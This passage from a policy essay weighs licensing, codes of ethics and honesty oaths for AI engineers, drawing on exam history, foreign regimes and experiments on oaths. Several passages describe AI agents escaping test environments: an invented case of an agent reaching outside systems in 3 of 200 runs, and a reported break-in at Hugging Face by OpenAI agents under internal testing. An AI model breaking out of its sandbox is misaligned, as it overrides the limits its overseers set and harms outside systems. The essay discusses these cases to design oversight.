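Knight and Leveson also foresaw a problem with the pass mark. Employers badly needed software engineers, so nobody would accept an exam that kept large numbers out. But an exam that tested only minimal competence would do little for the safety of a heart implant or an aircraft. The same problem would arise for AI if everyone who trained or tested a model needed a licence. The problem would be much smaller if the law required a licence only for the few people who approve the most dangerous systems, because a board could then set a hard exam without creating a shortage.

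They were also unsure whom to license, since a large project involves designers, coders, testers and managers, and even someone who builds a spreadsheet might count as writing software. This is less of an obstacle than they suggested. They themselves explain that a bridge needs only one licensed person to authorise the design, and a law could use the same approach for software.

### The exam that 81 people took

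Supporters of licensing carried on without the ACM. The NSPE, IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board formed a consortium, which began working with NCEES in 2007 to promote licences for software engineers. Together they produced an exam, which NCEES first offered in 2013.

Few people took the software engineering licensing exam. NCEES reported that by early 2018 it had held the exam five times for a total of 81 candidates, and only 19 people had registered for the next sitting. In April 2017, 15 people took the exam for the first time, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board accepted a recommendation to drop the software exam, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

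Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, explained to the NSPE that few people with software engineering degrees were even taking the fundamentals exam, and that without state boards regulating the profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". Candidates had little reason to spend months preparing for a licence that almost no employer asked for and almost no law required, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a good exam is possible.

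To bring the exam back or create one for AI, NCEES requires an accredited degree programme in the subject, a national society willing to support the exam, and letters from at least ten state boards showing that they need it. A study of what people in the field do and need to know comes next, and the boards must have a year's notice before the first sitting. Question writers must have an active engineering licence and be experts in the subject. Very few AI engineers are licensed, so NCEES would struggle to find people to write an AI exam.

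### Canada's protected title and Britain's charter

Canadian provinces leave licensing to self-governing bodies of engineers, which restrict the use of the word "engineer" more strictly than American boards do. When a computer science department in Newfoundland started a programme called "Software Engineering", the regulators asked it to change the name because its graduates wouldn't qualify as professional engineers. The dispute spread across the country. Three universities nonetheless had accredited software engineering programmes by June 2001, and Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software by 2002. Most of them had trained in related fields, such as electrical engineering.

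Canada had licensed software engineers when the United States had almost none, but it reserved little work for them. Canadian law requires a professional engineer to seal a bridge design, but it had no equivalent requirement for software, so employers could keep hiring unlicensed developers.

The Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), the province's regulator, asked a judge to stop Jobber, an Edmonton software company, from calling unlicensed employees "software engineers". The judge refused in November 2023. He found that these employees were not practising engineering as the law defined it, and that people could use the title as long as they didn't imply that APEGA had licensed them. By the end of that year, the legislature had amended the law to let software workers use the title.

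APEGA's loss to Jobber did the public little harm. If APEGA had won, Jobber could have renamed its staff "developers" and kept them doing the same work. A protected title would affect AI companies even less, since many of their staff already use other titles.

Britain lets anyone use the title "engineer." People with suitable training and experience can apply to become chartered engineers, and the BCS assesses applicants who work in computing. Chartered status is voluntary, and a decade after it became available to software engineers, most developers still showed little interest in it. Employers rarely asked for it because few developers had it, so developers saw no point in applying. A government could create demand for chartered status without a licensing law by requiring a chartered engineer to approve any AI system it buys for a hospital or a court.

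### Sharma's scheme

Sharma wants AI engineers to have their own licence instead of joining the existing system for professional engineers. One of her examples is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers examined 62 models meant to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest scans. They found none fit for clinical use, partly because of basic errors in training and testing. Some hospitals were already using similar tools. A licensed engineer who made such errors could lose her livelihood.

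| Question | Sharma's answer |
|---|---|
| Who needs a licence? | People who build commercial AI products |
| Who is exempt? | Academic researchers and open-source contributors |
| Who grants it? | A federal board of engineers and members of the public |
| Who writes the standards? | The board and professional associations, separately for fields such as medicine |
| Who disciplines? | A tribunal of the profession, with a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission possibly enforcing the standards |
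| What are the penalties? | As in medicine, from fines and extra training to loss of the licence |

Sharma would leave the exact definition of AI engineering to the board. She is sure it includes training models, but leaves open whether it includes compiling the data or testing the result. The board could create different levels of licence, as in medicine, where nurse practitioners may now do some work once reserved for doctors.

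Sharma would also make one person responsible for each product. In 1981 a walkway in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued afterwards that the engineer in charge of that part should have caught the mistake. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Under her scheme, whoever gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

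In the invented case of the AI agent that reached outside systems in 3 of 200 test runs, the manager couldn't overrule the engineer on his own if a release needed a seal. He would need her approval or another licensed engineer's, and a colleague who approved the release in her place would put his own licence at risk. The engineer would no longer have to depend on her colleagues sharing her principles, which is the weakness Luegenbiehl and Davis saw in a code that few people follow. Sharma compares this to medicine, where a hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make her care negligent.

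The right to refuse would depend on a standard that the engineer could cite, as doctors cite treatment guidelines, but no published standard specifies how many unexplained escapes are too many. A company might also look for an engineer who approves everything, a problem that licensing boards know from engineers who seal plans they have barely read. Under Sharma's scheme, an employer could still dismiss an engineer who refused, but she would keep her licence and could use it at another company, which is more than most whistleblowers have.

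A larger gap is that Sharma exempts engineers who explore the technology in laboratories, because they are not building systems for the public. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal tests. The people who designed the test environment might not have needed a licence unless the board defined commercial work broadly. A law meant to prevent such incidents should cover any work on a sufficiently capable model, whether or not the company intends to sell it.

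Sharma put less weight on legislation when she spoke to Gosier in October 2026. She said professionalising the field was "not a quick fix" like passing a law that requires licences. Engineers from different companies first need to be able to meet, share information and improve their skills, since "that's the way professions develop". Her article also puts education and professional associations before licences, so she hasn't reversed her position. But AI companies have strong reasons to keep their engineers from sharing information, and engineers may struggle to take even that first step without a legal duty to support them.

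### What lawmakers have proposed instead

No American legislator seems to have introduced a bill in 2025 or 2026 to license individual AI engineers. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists recent laws including Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate companies that develop AI, and a Virginia measure on independent organisations that verify AI systems. Civil Beat's *SB 2923* describes a Hawaii bill that would set up a state office for AI safety and require "affirmative proof of safety by artificial intelligence developers". A New Hampshire bill, listed in PRIA's *NH SB640*, deals with AI that provides services for which a person would need a professional licence, but does not address the qualifications of the people who build it.

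There are good reasons to regulate companies first. Only a handful train frontier models, and those companies have the test logs, the money and the power to stop a release. Mittelstadt, too, would focus more on companies than on individual engineers. Sharma objects that licensing companies or models would push talented engineers towards the largest firms, whereas an engineer with her own licence could leave and start a competitor.

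A state could combine the two approaches by requiring a company to prove that its model is safe and requiring a named, licensed engineer to sign the proof. The company would then have a reason to pay for good evidence, and the engineer would have a personal reason not to exaggerate it.

### Is there enough agreed knowledge to examine?

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has suggested treating software developers as professionals, doubts that AI engineers are ready for this, because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that this is why they should organise. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and accountants had to improvise when cryptocurrency appeared. No profession has complete standards, but each can still forbid the worst practices. Everyone would agree, for example, that an engineer should not use weather data from Mumbai to predict the weather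 in La Paz.

She is right about ordinary errors. The people who built the COVID-19 tools broke basic rules of data analysis. An exam could test whether candidates know those rules, can calculate an error rate from 200 runs, and can spot an opening in a test network. But engineers disagree far more about whether a model will behave well once it is more capable than its testers. A board could require engineers to investigate that question and report honestly what they found. Certifying that they can answer it would give the public the false assurance that White and Simons feared.

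AI also changes quickly, and with a three-year cycle, an exam published today would still be in use in late 2029. Sharma expects professionals to update their rules faster than legislators update statutes, which seems likely. Yet her model of a careful standard is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, one edition of which took six years to write. A board for AI would do better to test candidates on the slow-changing parts of the subject, such as statistics, security and experimental design, and to put the rest in practice rules that it can revise every few months.

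### Guilds, foreign rivals and open models

Economists have long complained that licensed occupations behave like guilds. *Texas Can Reduce More Barriers to Occupational Licenses*, from the Archbridge Institute, a think tank that favours looser rules, argues that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation and raises prices. Sharma concedes some of this. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she replies that even the harshest critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of the work and mistakes can do great harm.

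Her safeguards are to give the board as many members from outside the profession as practising engineers, to publish more about discipline and to let the government supervise the board. In a 2015 case about dentists in North Carolina, the Supreme Court also held that antitrust law can apply to state licensing boards. These safeguards are sensible, but they greatly reduce the self-policing that Sharma set out to create. AI needs them more than dentistry does because so many of its leading experts work for a few competing companies. A board made up of their employees might write rules that suited only those companies.

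A licence would also expose engineers to malpractice suits. American courts have so far rejected such suits over software because software engineering isn't a licensed profession. Sharma welcomes this liability and expects employers to buy the malpractice insurance, but Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would end up defining good engineering.

Companies could respond to an expensive licence by moving the work abroad. In her October interview Sharma said that comparably powerful models were coming out of China, and that little would slow this down without an agreement between countries. She meant a general slowdown, which is harder for one country to achieve alone than licensing. An American law could require a licensed engineer to approve any advanced AI product sold in the United States, wherever the company had trained it. Similarly, an engineer who works on a building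 generally needs a licence in the state where it will stand. Under such a law, a company that moved its laboratories abroad would still need a licensed engineer's approval unless it gave up its American customers. The law couldn't protect Americans from a dangerous model that someone ran in another country.

Open-source developers are harder to fit into the scheme. Sharma exempts them, along with laboratory researchers, on the grounds that they are not building systems for the public. Requiring a student to get a licence before posting a small improvement to a shared project would be absurd, but the public does use open models, including powerful ones that companies give away. Sharma imagines AI engineers prohibiting the release of highly capable models' weights, so that Meta couldn't order its employees to release them. An employee who published the weights for the company would presumably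 be breaking the rule, while a volunteer who published an equally capable model would be exempt. It would make more sense to base the exemption on what the model can do than on who releases it, since a volunteer group with enough computing power to train a frontier model could probably find a licensed engineer.

### Responsible charge when AI agents write the code

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a licensed AI engineer would spend much of her time directing and checking work that she didn't do. Licensing boards are used to this, because senior engineers have long sealed drawings by their juniors. But a junior engineer works at a human pace and can explain a choice afterward. An AI agent might write 20,000 lines of code overnight. A careful reader who covers 300 lines an hour would need about 67 hours to review them, and the agent could write several times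 as much in that time.

According to a position statement that NCEES adopted in 2025, licensed engineers remain responsible for decisions that involve AI, must check its results independently before using them, and may not use it to work outside their own competence. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks for more in the AI guidelines it approved in July 2025. An engineer has to supervise the work while it is in progress, keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

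That last requirement makes sense for a drainage calculation, which an engineer can repeat by hand. It makes less sense for a large program, since she might be able to write any single part but would need years to write the whole. Nobody could meet it for a trained model, because an automated process produces the model's billions of numbers and no engineer could work them out herself. The board wrote its guidelines for engineers who use AI, and a law for engineers who build AI couldn't simply copy them.

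| State | What responsible charge requires | Could an engineer seal 20,000 lines that an agent wrote overnight? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Make the engineering decisions, or review and approve them | Possibly, if "decisions" means the main design choices and not every line |
| Alabama | Direct control and personal supervision | Doubtful if she was asleep |
| North Carolina | Supervise work in progress and be able to reproduce it without AI | Almost certainly not |

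California's approach looks the most promising for AI, if the law specifies which decisions the engineer must make. In the invented case, the engineer in responsible charge would decide, before the agent started work, which systems it may reach, which tests it must pass and who can shut it down. The next day she would read the code that controls access to passwords and networks, perhaps 500 of the 20,000 lines, which might take her less than two hours. She could use automated tests and mathematical proofs to check much of the rest. A board could later ask her to explain each decision and show the evidence she had at the time.

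The agent may have left something harmful in the 19,500 lines she didn't read. She could ask a second AI to check them, but if both were copies of the same model, the second might miss the same problems. This is another reason to put the main safety controls outside the code the agent writes, where it can't change them. The need for review also limits how many agents one engineer can supervise. If a company ran a hundred every night, she might have time to review the critical code from only four or five the next day. She would have to refuse to seal the rest, and the company would have to hire more licensed engineers or run fewer agents. Some companies would consider the cost ruinous, but this limit is the main way responsible charge could make them more careful.

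### What discipline by a licensing board looks like

APEGA received 127 complaints in the year covered by its annual report (APEGA, 2025), as well as 124 inquiries, which don't start an investigation.

| What the complaint alleged | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional conduct only | 95 | 75% |
| Unskilled practice only | 4 | 3% |
| Both | 28 | 22% |

APEGA registers roughly 70,000 people, so it received about one complaint for every 550 of them. The ACM receives at most about one complaint a year under its code of ethics for every 10,000 members. People have more reason to complain to a body that can stop an engineer from practising than to a voluntary society that can do little more than expel a member, so the difference doesn't mean that Alberta's engineers behave worse.

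Professional investigators, who average more than 20 years of experience, gather the evidence for APEGA. Volunteers from the two professions then decide whether to send the case to a formal disciplinary hearing, close it for lack of evidence or agree on another resolution with the parties, which may include a letter advising the engineer on how to improve. The figures count allegations, so they don't show how many of the engineers had done anything wrong.

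Only a quarter of the complaints alleged unskilled practice, alone or with other allegations. Clients can usually tell when an engineer has been dishonest or has ignored them, but may not notice a bad calculation until something breaks. This imbalance would probably be worse in AI, because most of the people who could recognise a poor safety test work for the company that ran it. A board for AI engineers would need investigators who could understand test records and the power to inspect those records without waiting for a complaint.

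A licensing board for AI engineers would need money. Sharma cites descriptions of American medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", even though they oversee one of the most respected professions in the country. AI companies can pay an experienced engineer far more than a government board can, so a board might have to borrow experts from universities or charge the companies a fee for each model it inspects.

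Even a well-funded licensing board usually acts after the harm, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But if its authority had covered internal tests, it could have asked afterwards which engineer had judged the test environment secure and on what evidence. If that engineer had ignored a known leak, the board could have taken away her licence, and no other company could then have hired her to do the same job.

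## Testing whether codes and oaths change behaviour

Almost no AI engineers answer to a licensing board, so for now a code or an oath can protect the public only by changing what engineers choose to do. Researchers have rarely tested whether it would. Only one experiment appears to have tested whether the ACM's code affects software developers' decisions. Researchers have studied oaths more, but mostly in games where people can earn a little money by lying.

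### The ACM's code and eleven dilemmas

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

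Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. More than half of the dilemmas came from questions developers had posted online, on subjects such as user data collection, code quality and the responsibility to report problems.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether students looked at the code, and excluding two who barely looked at it didn't change the result. They didn't track this for professionals, so some may have skipped it.

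One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Participants had to decide whether they would build such software.

| Group | Would build the cheat | Unsure | Chose the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
| Students not shown it | 7 of 34 (21%) | 3 | 24 |
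| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 of 56 (38%) | 3 | 32 |

McNamara and colleagues label the answers only A and B in their table, but A must mean building the cheat. They report that none of the 19 students who recalled the Volkswagen scandal chose to build it. At most the other 44 students could have done so, but 47 chose B, so B can't mean building the cheat.

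Four in ten professionals said they would build it, twice the share of students. Experienced developers may be more used to doing what a company asks, or more candid about it.

Of the 44 students who didn't mention the Volkswagen scandal, 12 chose to build the cheat, compared with none of the 19 who mentioned it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if someone helped them connect their own decisions with notorious cases. This idea is promising, but the researchers didn't choose at random which students knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more careful in general, or may have recognised the dilemma and known that building the cheat had ended in disgrace. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the same pattern holds for professionals.

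### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The researchers warn that their samples were small, but don't calculate how large an effect they could have detected. A standard calculation, made here from their group sizes, suggests that the effect would have to be very large. Suppose half of the professionals would choose a certain answer without seeing the code. With about 50 people in each group, the code would have to change that share by roughly 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For the smaller groups of students, the figure is about 35 points. The researchers' correction for running 11 tests would raise both figures.

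The professionals' answers don't rule out a substantial effect. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of those shown the code chose one action, compared with 50% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the emissions dilemma, professionals shown the code were 5 percentage points more likely to build the cheat, but the 95% interval runs from 13 points less likely to 24 points more likely. The results are therefore still consistent with a code that persuades a third of those who would otherwise build the cheat to refuse.

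The comparison group had also just read that the company valued strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested whether the ACM's code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics, which is a harder test than comparing the code with no mention of ethics. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and participants couldn't propose a third option, such as going over a manager's head, which is often what the codes recommend.

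The result is good evidence against a large, immediate effect from handing developers a code. An AI company probably won't have fewer dangerous releases just because it emails one to its staff. But a modest effect remains possible. The experiment also didn't test whether a code helps engineers back one another up, which Luegenbiehl and Davis consider a code's main purpose, because participants filled in a questionnaire alone, with no colleagues involved and no job at risk.

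Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that the ACM was admirable for keeping its code up to date, but that the profession now had to ask what else would promote ethical behaviour. In the eight years since, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment or run a similar one on AI engineers.

### Having a code and enforcing it

Researchers have studied companies' own codes for longer, with mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Susan Harrington's 1996 study of people who worked with information systems, which found that codes did little to discourage abuses such as breaking into computers or writing viruses. People's tendency to deny responsibility for their actions had a larger effect.

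In 2008 Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of business codes. About a third found that the codes worked and another third found no significant effect, while most of the rest had weak or mixed results. This may partly be because studies treat codes that managers enforce the same as codes they don't. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and two colleagues separated the two. It found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but people made fewer of them where the organisation enforced its code.

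Companies that enforce their codes may also hire more carefully or have better managers, so enforcement might only partly explain their better behaviour. Even so, the finding offers little support for the codes of the ACM and the IEEE, which seldom, if ever, discipline anyone for endangering the public. Their codes are probably most comparable to those of companies that have a code but don't enforce it.

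The societies could reply that their codes work slowly, through education. Erin Cech and Cynthia Finelli tested something close to this in 2024 with a survey of practising American engineers. Those who had learned about their duties to public welfare in engineering classes understood these duties better than other engineers. Training at work or through a professional society had comparatively little effect, and nearly a third said they had never had any such training. The survey can't prove that the classes caused the difference, since engineers who already cared about public welfare may have paid more attention in class and remembered more. But it suggests that a society with a small budget might do more good by getting its code into degree courses than by sending it to members. For AI engineers, those would have to include courses in mathematics and computer science.

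### Twenty-one oaths in a tax game

An oath requires people to say or sign something, so it may affect them more than a code they have only read. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money by sorting numbers online, then reported their income and paid tax on it. The tax was 35% and went to the Red Cross, and participants could lie without penalty (Scientific American, *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*).

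Experts proposed and selected 21 honesty oaths for the test. Each participant took one oath, except for a comparison group of 953 who took none. The researchers measured compliance, the share of their true income that participants declared. Compliance averaged 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% with one. Ten of the 21 oaths raised it significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

| What the oath emphasised | Example of the wording | Result |
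|---|---|---|
| The exact act | Honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | Best, up 8.5 points |
| The rule | "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | Second best |
| No middle ground | "Either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Modest improvement |
| What others think | Most people agree that honest reporting is right | Modest improvement |
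| Good character | "I am an honest person" | No significant effect |
| Trust in society | "Honesty fosters trust in society" | No significant effect |

Under the most effective oath, 18.5% of people under-reported their income, compared with 31.3% of those who took no oath. Young (2025) reports in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that the researchers think a specific promise makes it harder for people to cheat and still think of themselves as honest. It is harder to dismiss a small lie about income after promising to report income honestly than after promising to be a good person.

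This is a problem for most of the oaths drafted for AI engineers, which are about humanity, wisdom and restraint. Canadian engineers' promise not to pass bad workmanship is closer to what worked. A promise to report every failed safety test would also be closer, but nobody has made one the centre of an AI oath.

When people take an oath may also matter. Oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income than before starting work. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, from the business school of one of the researchers, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. But both groups swore and reported their income within a single online session. An engineer who swears an oath at graduation may not face her hardest decision for another ten years, and the tax game can't show whether any of the effect would last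 that long.

On average, oaths worked no better when people retyped them than when they ticked a box, but retyping did make the most effective oath work better. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, so a committee that chooses an oath because its members find the wording moving may not be choosing the most effective one.

Other experiments suggest that the typical effect is small by the usual conventions. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies in which oaths reduced dishonesty by an average of about an eighth of a standard deviation. In one of the studies, the oath made people more dishonest, perhaps because they resented it. Earlier researchers often found no effect, especially outside the laboratory.

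In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 41% of the messages that future managers sent in a game were dishonest when they had taken a truth-telling oath, compared with 56% when they had not, although chance could fairly easily explain a gap of that size. The oath did much more to prevent lies that hurt the other player than lies that benefited both. This is worrying for AI because an engineer who plays down a test result may sincerely believe that customers want the product as much as the company does, and so not see herself as hurting anyone.

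### Who knows about the promise

*Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) reports a much larger effect of oaths in an experiment in Lyon. An adviser looked at three cards, each with an even chance of having a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor decided whether to invest, and a computer then picked one of the cards. Those who invested made money if the card had a star and lost money if it was blank. The adviser earned far more if the investor invested, whether or not the card had a star.

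An adviser who claimed three stars could be caught, because a blank card would disprove the claim. An adviser who saw one star and claimed two could not be caught, because either kind of card was consistent with the claim. Some advisers swore on their honour to behave honestly and always tell the truth. In one version the investors knew about this oath, and in another only the advisers did.

| | Always told the truth | Told at least one lie that could be exposed | Told at least one deniable lie |
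|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 9% | 71% | 87% |
| Oath that investors didn't know about | 40% | 33% | 56% |
| Oath that investors knew about | 74% | 12% | 23% |

About half of the improvement came from swearing the oath and half from the investors knowing about it. Advisers apparently disliked looking like oath-breakers, even to strangers they would never meet. Several who told the truth under the private oath said they cared more about their honour or keeping their word than about the money.

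Some advisers lied despite taking a public oath. Among them, lies that could be exposed were much rarer than among liars who had taken no oath, but deniable lies were about as common. Most of the ways to mislead people about an AI system are deniable. For example, if a team leaves out three odd test runs as artefacts, nobody outside the company can easily show that this was dishonest. An oath would probably work best alongside records that could expose these lies, such as logs that the team can't edit.

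Two differences may explain why a general promise to be honest worked so well in Lyon when vague oaths did so badly in the tax game. The Lyon advisers only had to announce a number, so a promise to tell the truth was already specific. Their lies also hurt a particular person in the same session, while the tax game's losses fell on a large charity. An AI engineer writing a safety report is somewhere between the two, because she knows what the truth is but may not know who will be harmed if she distorts it.

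Kingsuwankul and colleagues also tested whether oaths make people more trusting. They matched new investors with the announcements of earlier advisers who had sworn the oath. Investors who met mostly honest advisers came to trust them without knowing about any oath. Investors who knew about the oath but met advisers who often lied invested about as cautiously as people whose advisers had sworn nothing. The public would probably judge AI engineers by what their products do, too. If a company wants its staff to swear an oath mainly to reassure people, the reassurance is likely to wear off after the first bad incident.

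### The Dutch banker's oath

The Netherlands introduced a mandatory oath for bank directors in 2013, after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended it to all bank employees in January 2015. About 87,000 people have had to take it. They promise, among other things, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to "make the customer's interests central" when doing so. An independent foundation can discipline those who break the oath.

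In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2021), Weitzel and Kirchler tested whether the oath affected the advice customers received. Between August 2019 and March 2020 they sent 51 professional auditors to 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor posed as a customer who wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and was thinking of borrowing the money, but who also had €12,000 in savings and no plans for it. The customer-friendly advice was to use the savings, but the bank would earn more from a loan.

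At a third of the branches, the auditor began by mentioning the banker's oath and asking what it was for. At another third, the auditor asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath. At the rest, the auditor went straight to the question about the car.

| How the visit began | Advisers who favoured the loan |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 31 of 67 (46%) |
| A question about clients' interests | 24 of 67 (36%) |
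| A question about the oath | 20 of 67 (30%) |

The audit tested the effect of reminding advisers of an oath they had all already sworn, so it can't show how they would have behaved without the oath. Nearly half of them pushed an unnecessary loan when nobody mentioned the oath, which suggests that swearing it once, some years earlier, had limited effect.

The question about the oath reduced this share by 16 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 33 points. The question mostly made advisers more neutral. The share who favoured neither option rose from 4.5% to 17.9%, but the average strength of the advice hardly changed. Advisers may also have thought that a customer who asked about the oath was more likely to complain, although the risk was tiny. The foundation made only 21 rulings in 2019, about one for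 every 4,000 people under oath.

Weitzel and Kirchler think that mentioning the oath did more than draw attention to customers, because the question about clients' interests had no significant effect. This inference is weak, since the results of the two reminders differed by only four branches out of 67, which could easily be chance. A bank or an AI company might do nearly as well by having someone ask a similar question at the start of every meeting.

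The audit is nonetheless the most relevant of these experiments to AI, because the advisers were real employees choosing between their employer's interest and an outsider's. Dutch advisers haven't been allowed to earn commissions since 2013, so those who pushed the loan gained little from it personally. They seem to have been doing what they thought the bank wanted, which is also the most likely reason an AI engineer would approve a release she has doubts about.

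Other research on finance has tested alternatives such as ethics training and integrity pledges. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an audit by Harms, which found that an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank did not improve the bank's advice. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite a study of Dutch accountants who had to take an integrity pledge. Companies whose finance chiefs took it made less use of discretionary accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make their results look better. This is some of the best evidence that a professional pledge can change behaviour at work, because it compares people who took one with people who didn't. However, the accountants already had agreed standards for what honest accounts look like, and most AI engineers have no equivalent for their own work.

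### What bankers and their customers thought

*Swearing to be a Good Banker* (Loonen and Rutgers, 2016) reports a survey of 329 bank employees and 477 consumers from March 2014, before the bankers' oath applied to all staff. The researchers reached respondents through a financial newspaper, a financial website and two professional bodies. Among the employees, 61% disagreed that an oath would improve their behaviour and 19% agreed. Consumers were almost evenly divided, with 36% disagreeing and 35% agreeing. When asked whether the oath would work, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the finance minister who extended it, replied, "The truth is, we don't know."

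These answers are poor evidence about the oath's effects. The respondents were guessing about the future, and the employees had a reason to dislike a promise the government was about to force on them. Experts also guessed badly. Before the audit results came out, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch policy experts to predict them. The experts expected advisers to favour the loan 63% of the time without a reminder and 37% after a question about the oath, a much larger drop than the real one.

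But the survey did find a problem with the wording, because bankers and consumers disagreed about what putting the customer first means. For example, 21% of consumers but only 4% of bank employees thought it meant not offering complex financial products. AI engineers and the public will find it much harder to agree on the interests of humanity, since even bankers and consumers disagree about the interests of a single customer.

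Many Dutch people don't know about the banker's oath. Kingsuwankul and colleagues asked 198 Dutch residents about it, and only 53% said it certainly or probably existed. In France, which has no such oath, 28% gave the same answers, so some of the Dutch were probably guessing. This matters because the Lyon experiment suggests that an oath has much less effect when the people it protects have never heard of it.

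### Temptations in an AI laboratory

An engineer at an AI company faces different pressures from a participant in an experiment who can earn money by misreporting how many numbers she has sorted. The engineer's pressures are likely to include a launch date, a manager who has already made up his mind, colleagues who will have to work all weekend if she objects, and shares whose value depends on the product. She may also believe that a less careful rival will release something similar next month. Often she can give in to these pressures without lying, by accepting a convenient explanation or deciding not to run one more test.

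The experiments are a better guide to some of these situations than to others. An engineer who knows about a failure and is tempted to hide it is in a position quite like that of the advisers in Lyon, and a specific promise might well help her. So was the manager in the invented case of the agent that escaped its test environment, who told customers that the tests had gone well.

An honesty oath would do less for someone who has misjudged the evidence in good faith. OpenAI's staff didn't know for several days that their agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they couldn't have disclosed it during that time. A promise might have helped only if it had made somebody check the test environment more carefully beforehand. None of the experiments measured how carefully people checked. In the tax game everyone knew their own income, and in Lyon the adviser could see all three cards.

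None of these studies tested whether people will resist pressure from a boss. The Dutch advisers could recommend the savings without asking permission, and the bank missed out on a small loan when a customer took that advice. Delaying a frontier model could cost an AI company far more, and the engineer responsible would have to justify the delay. An effect of 10 or 15 points in a bank could disappear under that pressure. It could also grow if a signed promise gives engineers a reason they can cite when a manager pressures them.

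### A trial that a laboratory or society could run

A professional society could test this directly. It would recruit volunteers who build or test AI systems and ask each to review the safety file for an imaginary product. The logs would contain three easily missed runs in which an agent reached an outside system for no known reason. The manager would send a message describing the tests as clean and asking for approval by the end of the day. Reviewers could approve the release, refuse, set conditions or write to someone more senior.

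The society would divide the reviewers into two groups at random. Just before deciding, one group would sign a receipt for the file. The other would type out a specific promise:

> I will report every failed test run that I can't explain, whatever anyone asks me to leave out.

The main result would be the share of each group that reported the three runs. Everyone should also review a second file with nothing wrong in it, because otherwise a promise that frightened people into refusing every release would look like a success.

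The smaller the effect the society wants to detect, the more reviewers it needs. The figures below assume that half of the reviewers who make no promise would report the runs, and they give the trial a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share who report the runs, without and with the promise | Reviewers in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 186 |
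| 50% and 65% | 170 | 340 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 776 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 3,130 |

A ten-point improvement is a reasonable target because it would be large enough to matter, and the best oath in the tax game reduced the share of dishonest people by nearly 13 points. The ACM could find 776 reviewers if enough of its members work on AI, since that number is less than 1% of its membership.

A single company would struggle to spare that many engineers, but it could ask fewer engineers to review six faulty files each. Researchers learn less from six decisions by one person than from one decision by each of six people, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one reviewer's decisions is about 0.3, which is only a guess, the company would need 162 engineers in each group, or 324 altogether.

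Either version could include a third group who read a one-page account of the Hugging Face break-in instead of signing a promise. Randomly assigning who reads about the scandal would test the idea that McNamara and colleagues took from the Volkswagen dilemma. Comparing the other two groups with the first requires a stricter test of significance, so the study would need about 470 people in each group, or 1,410 in all.

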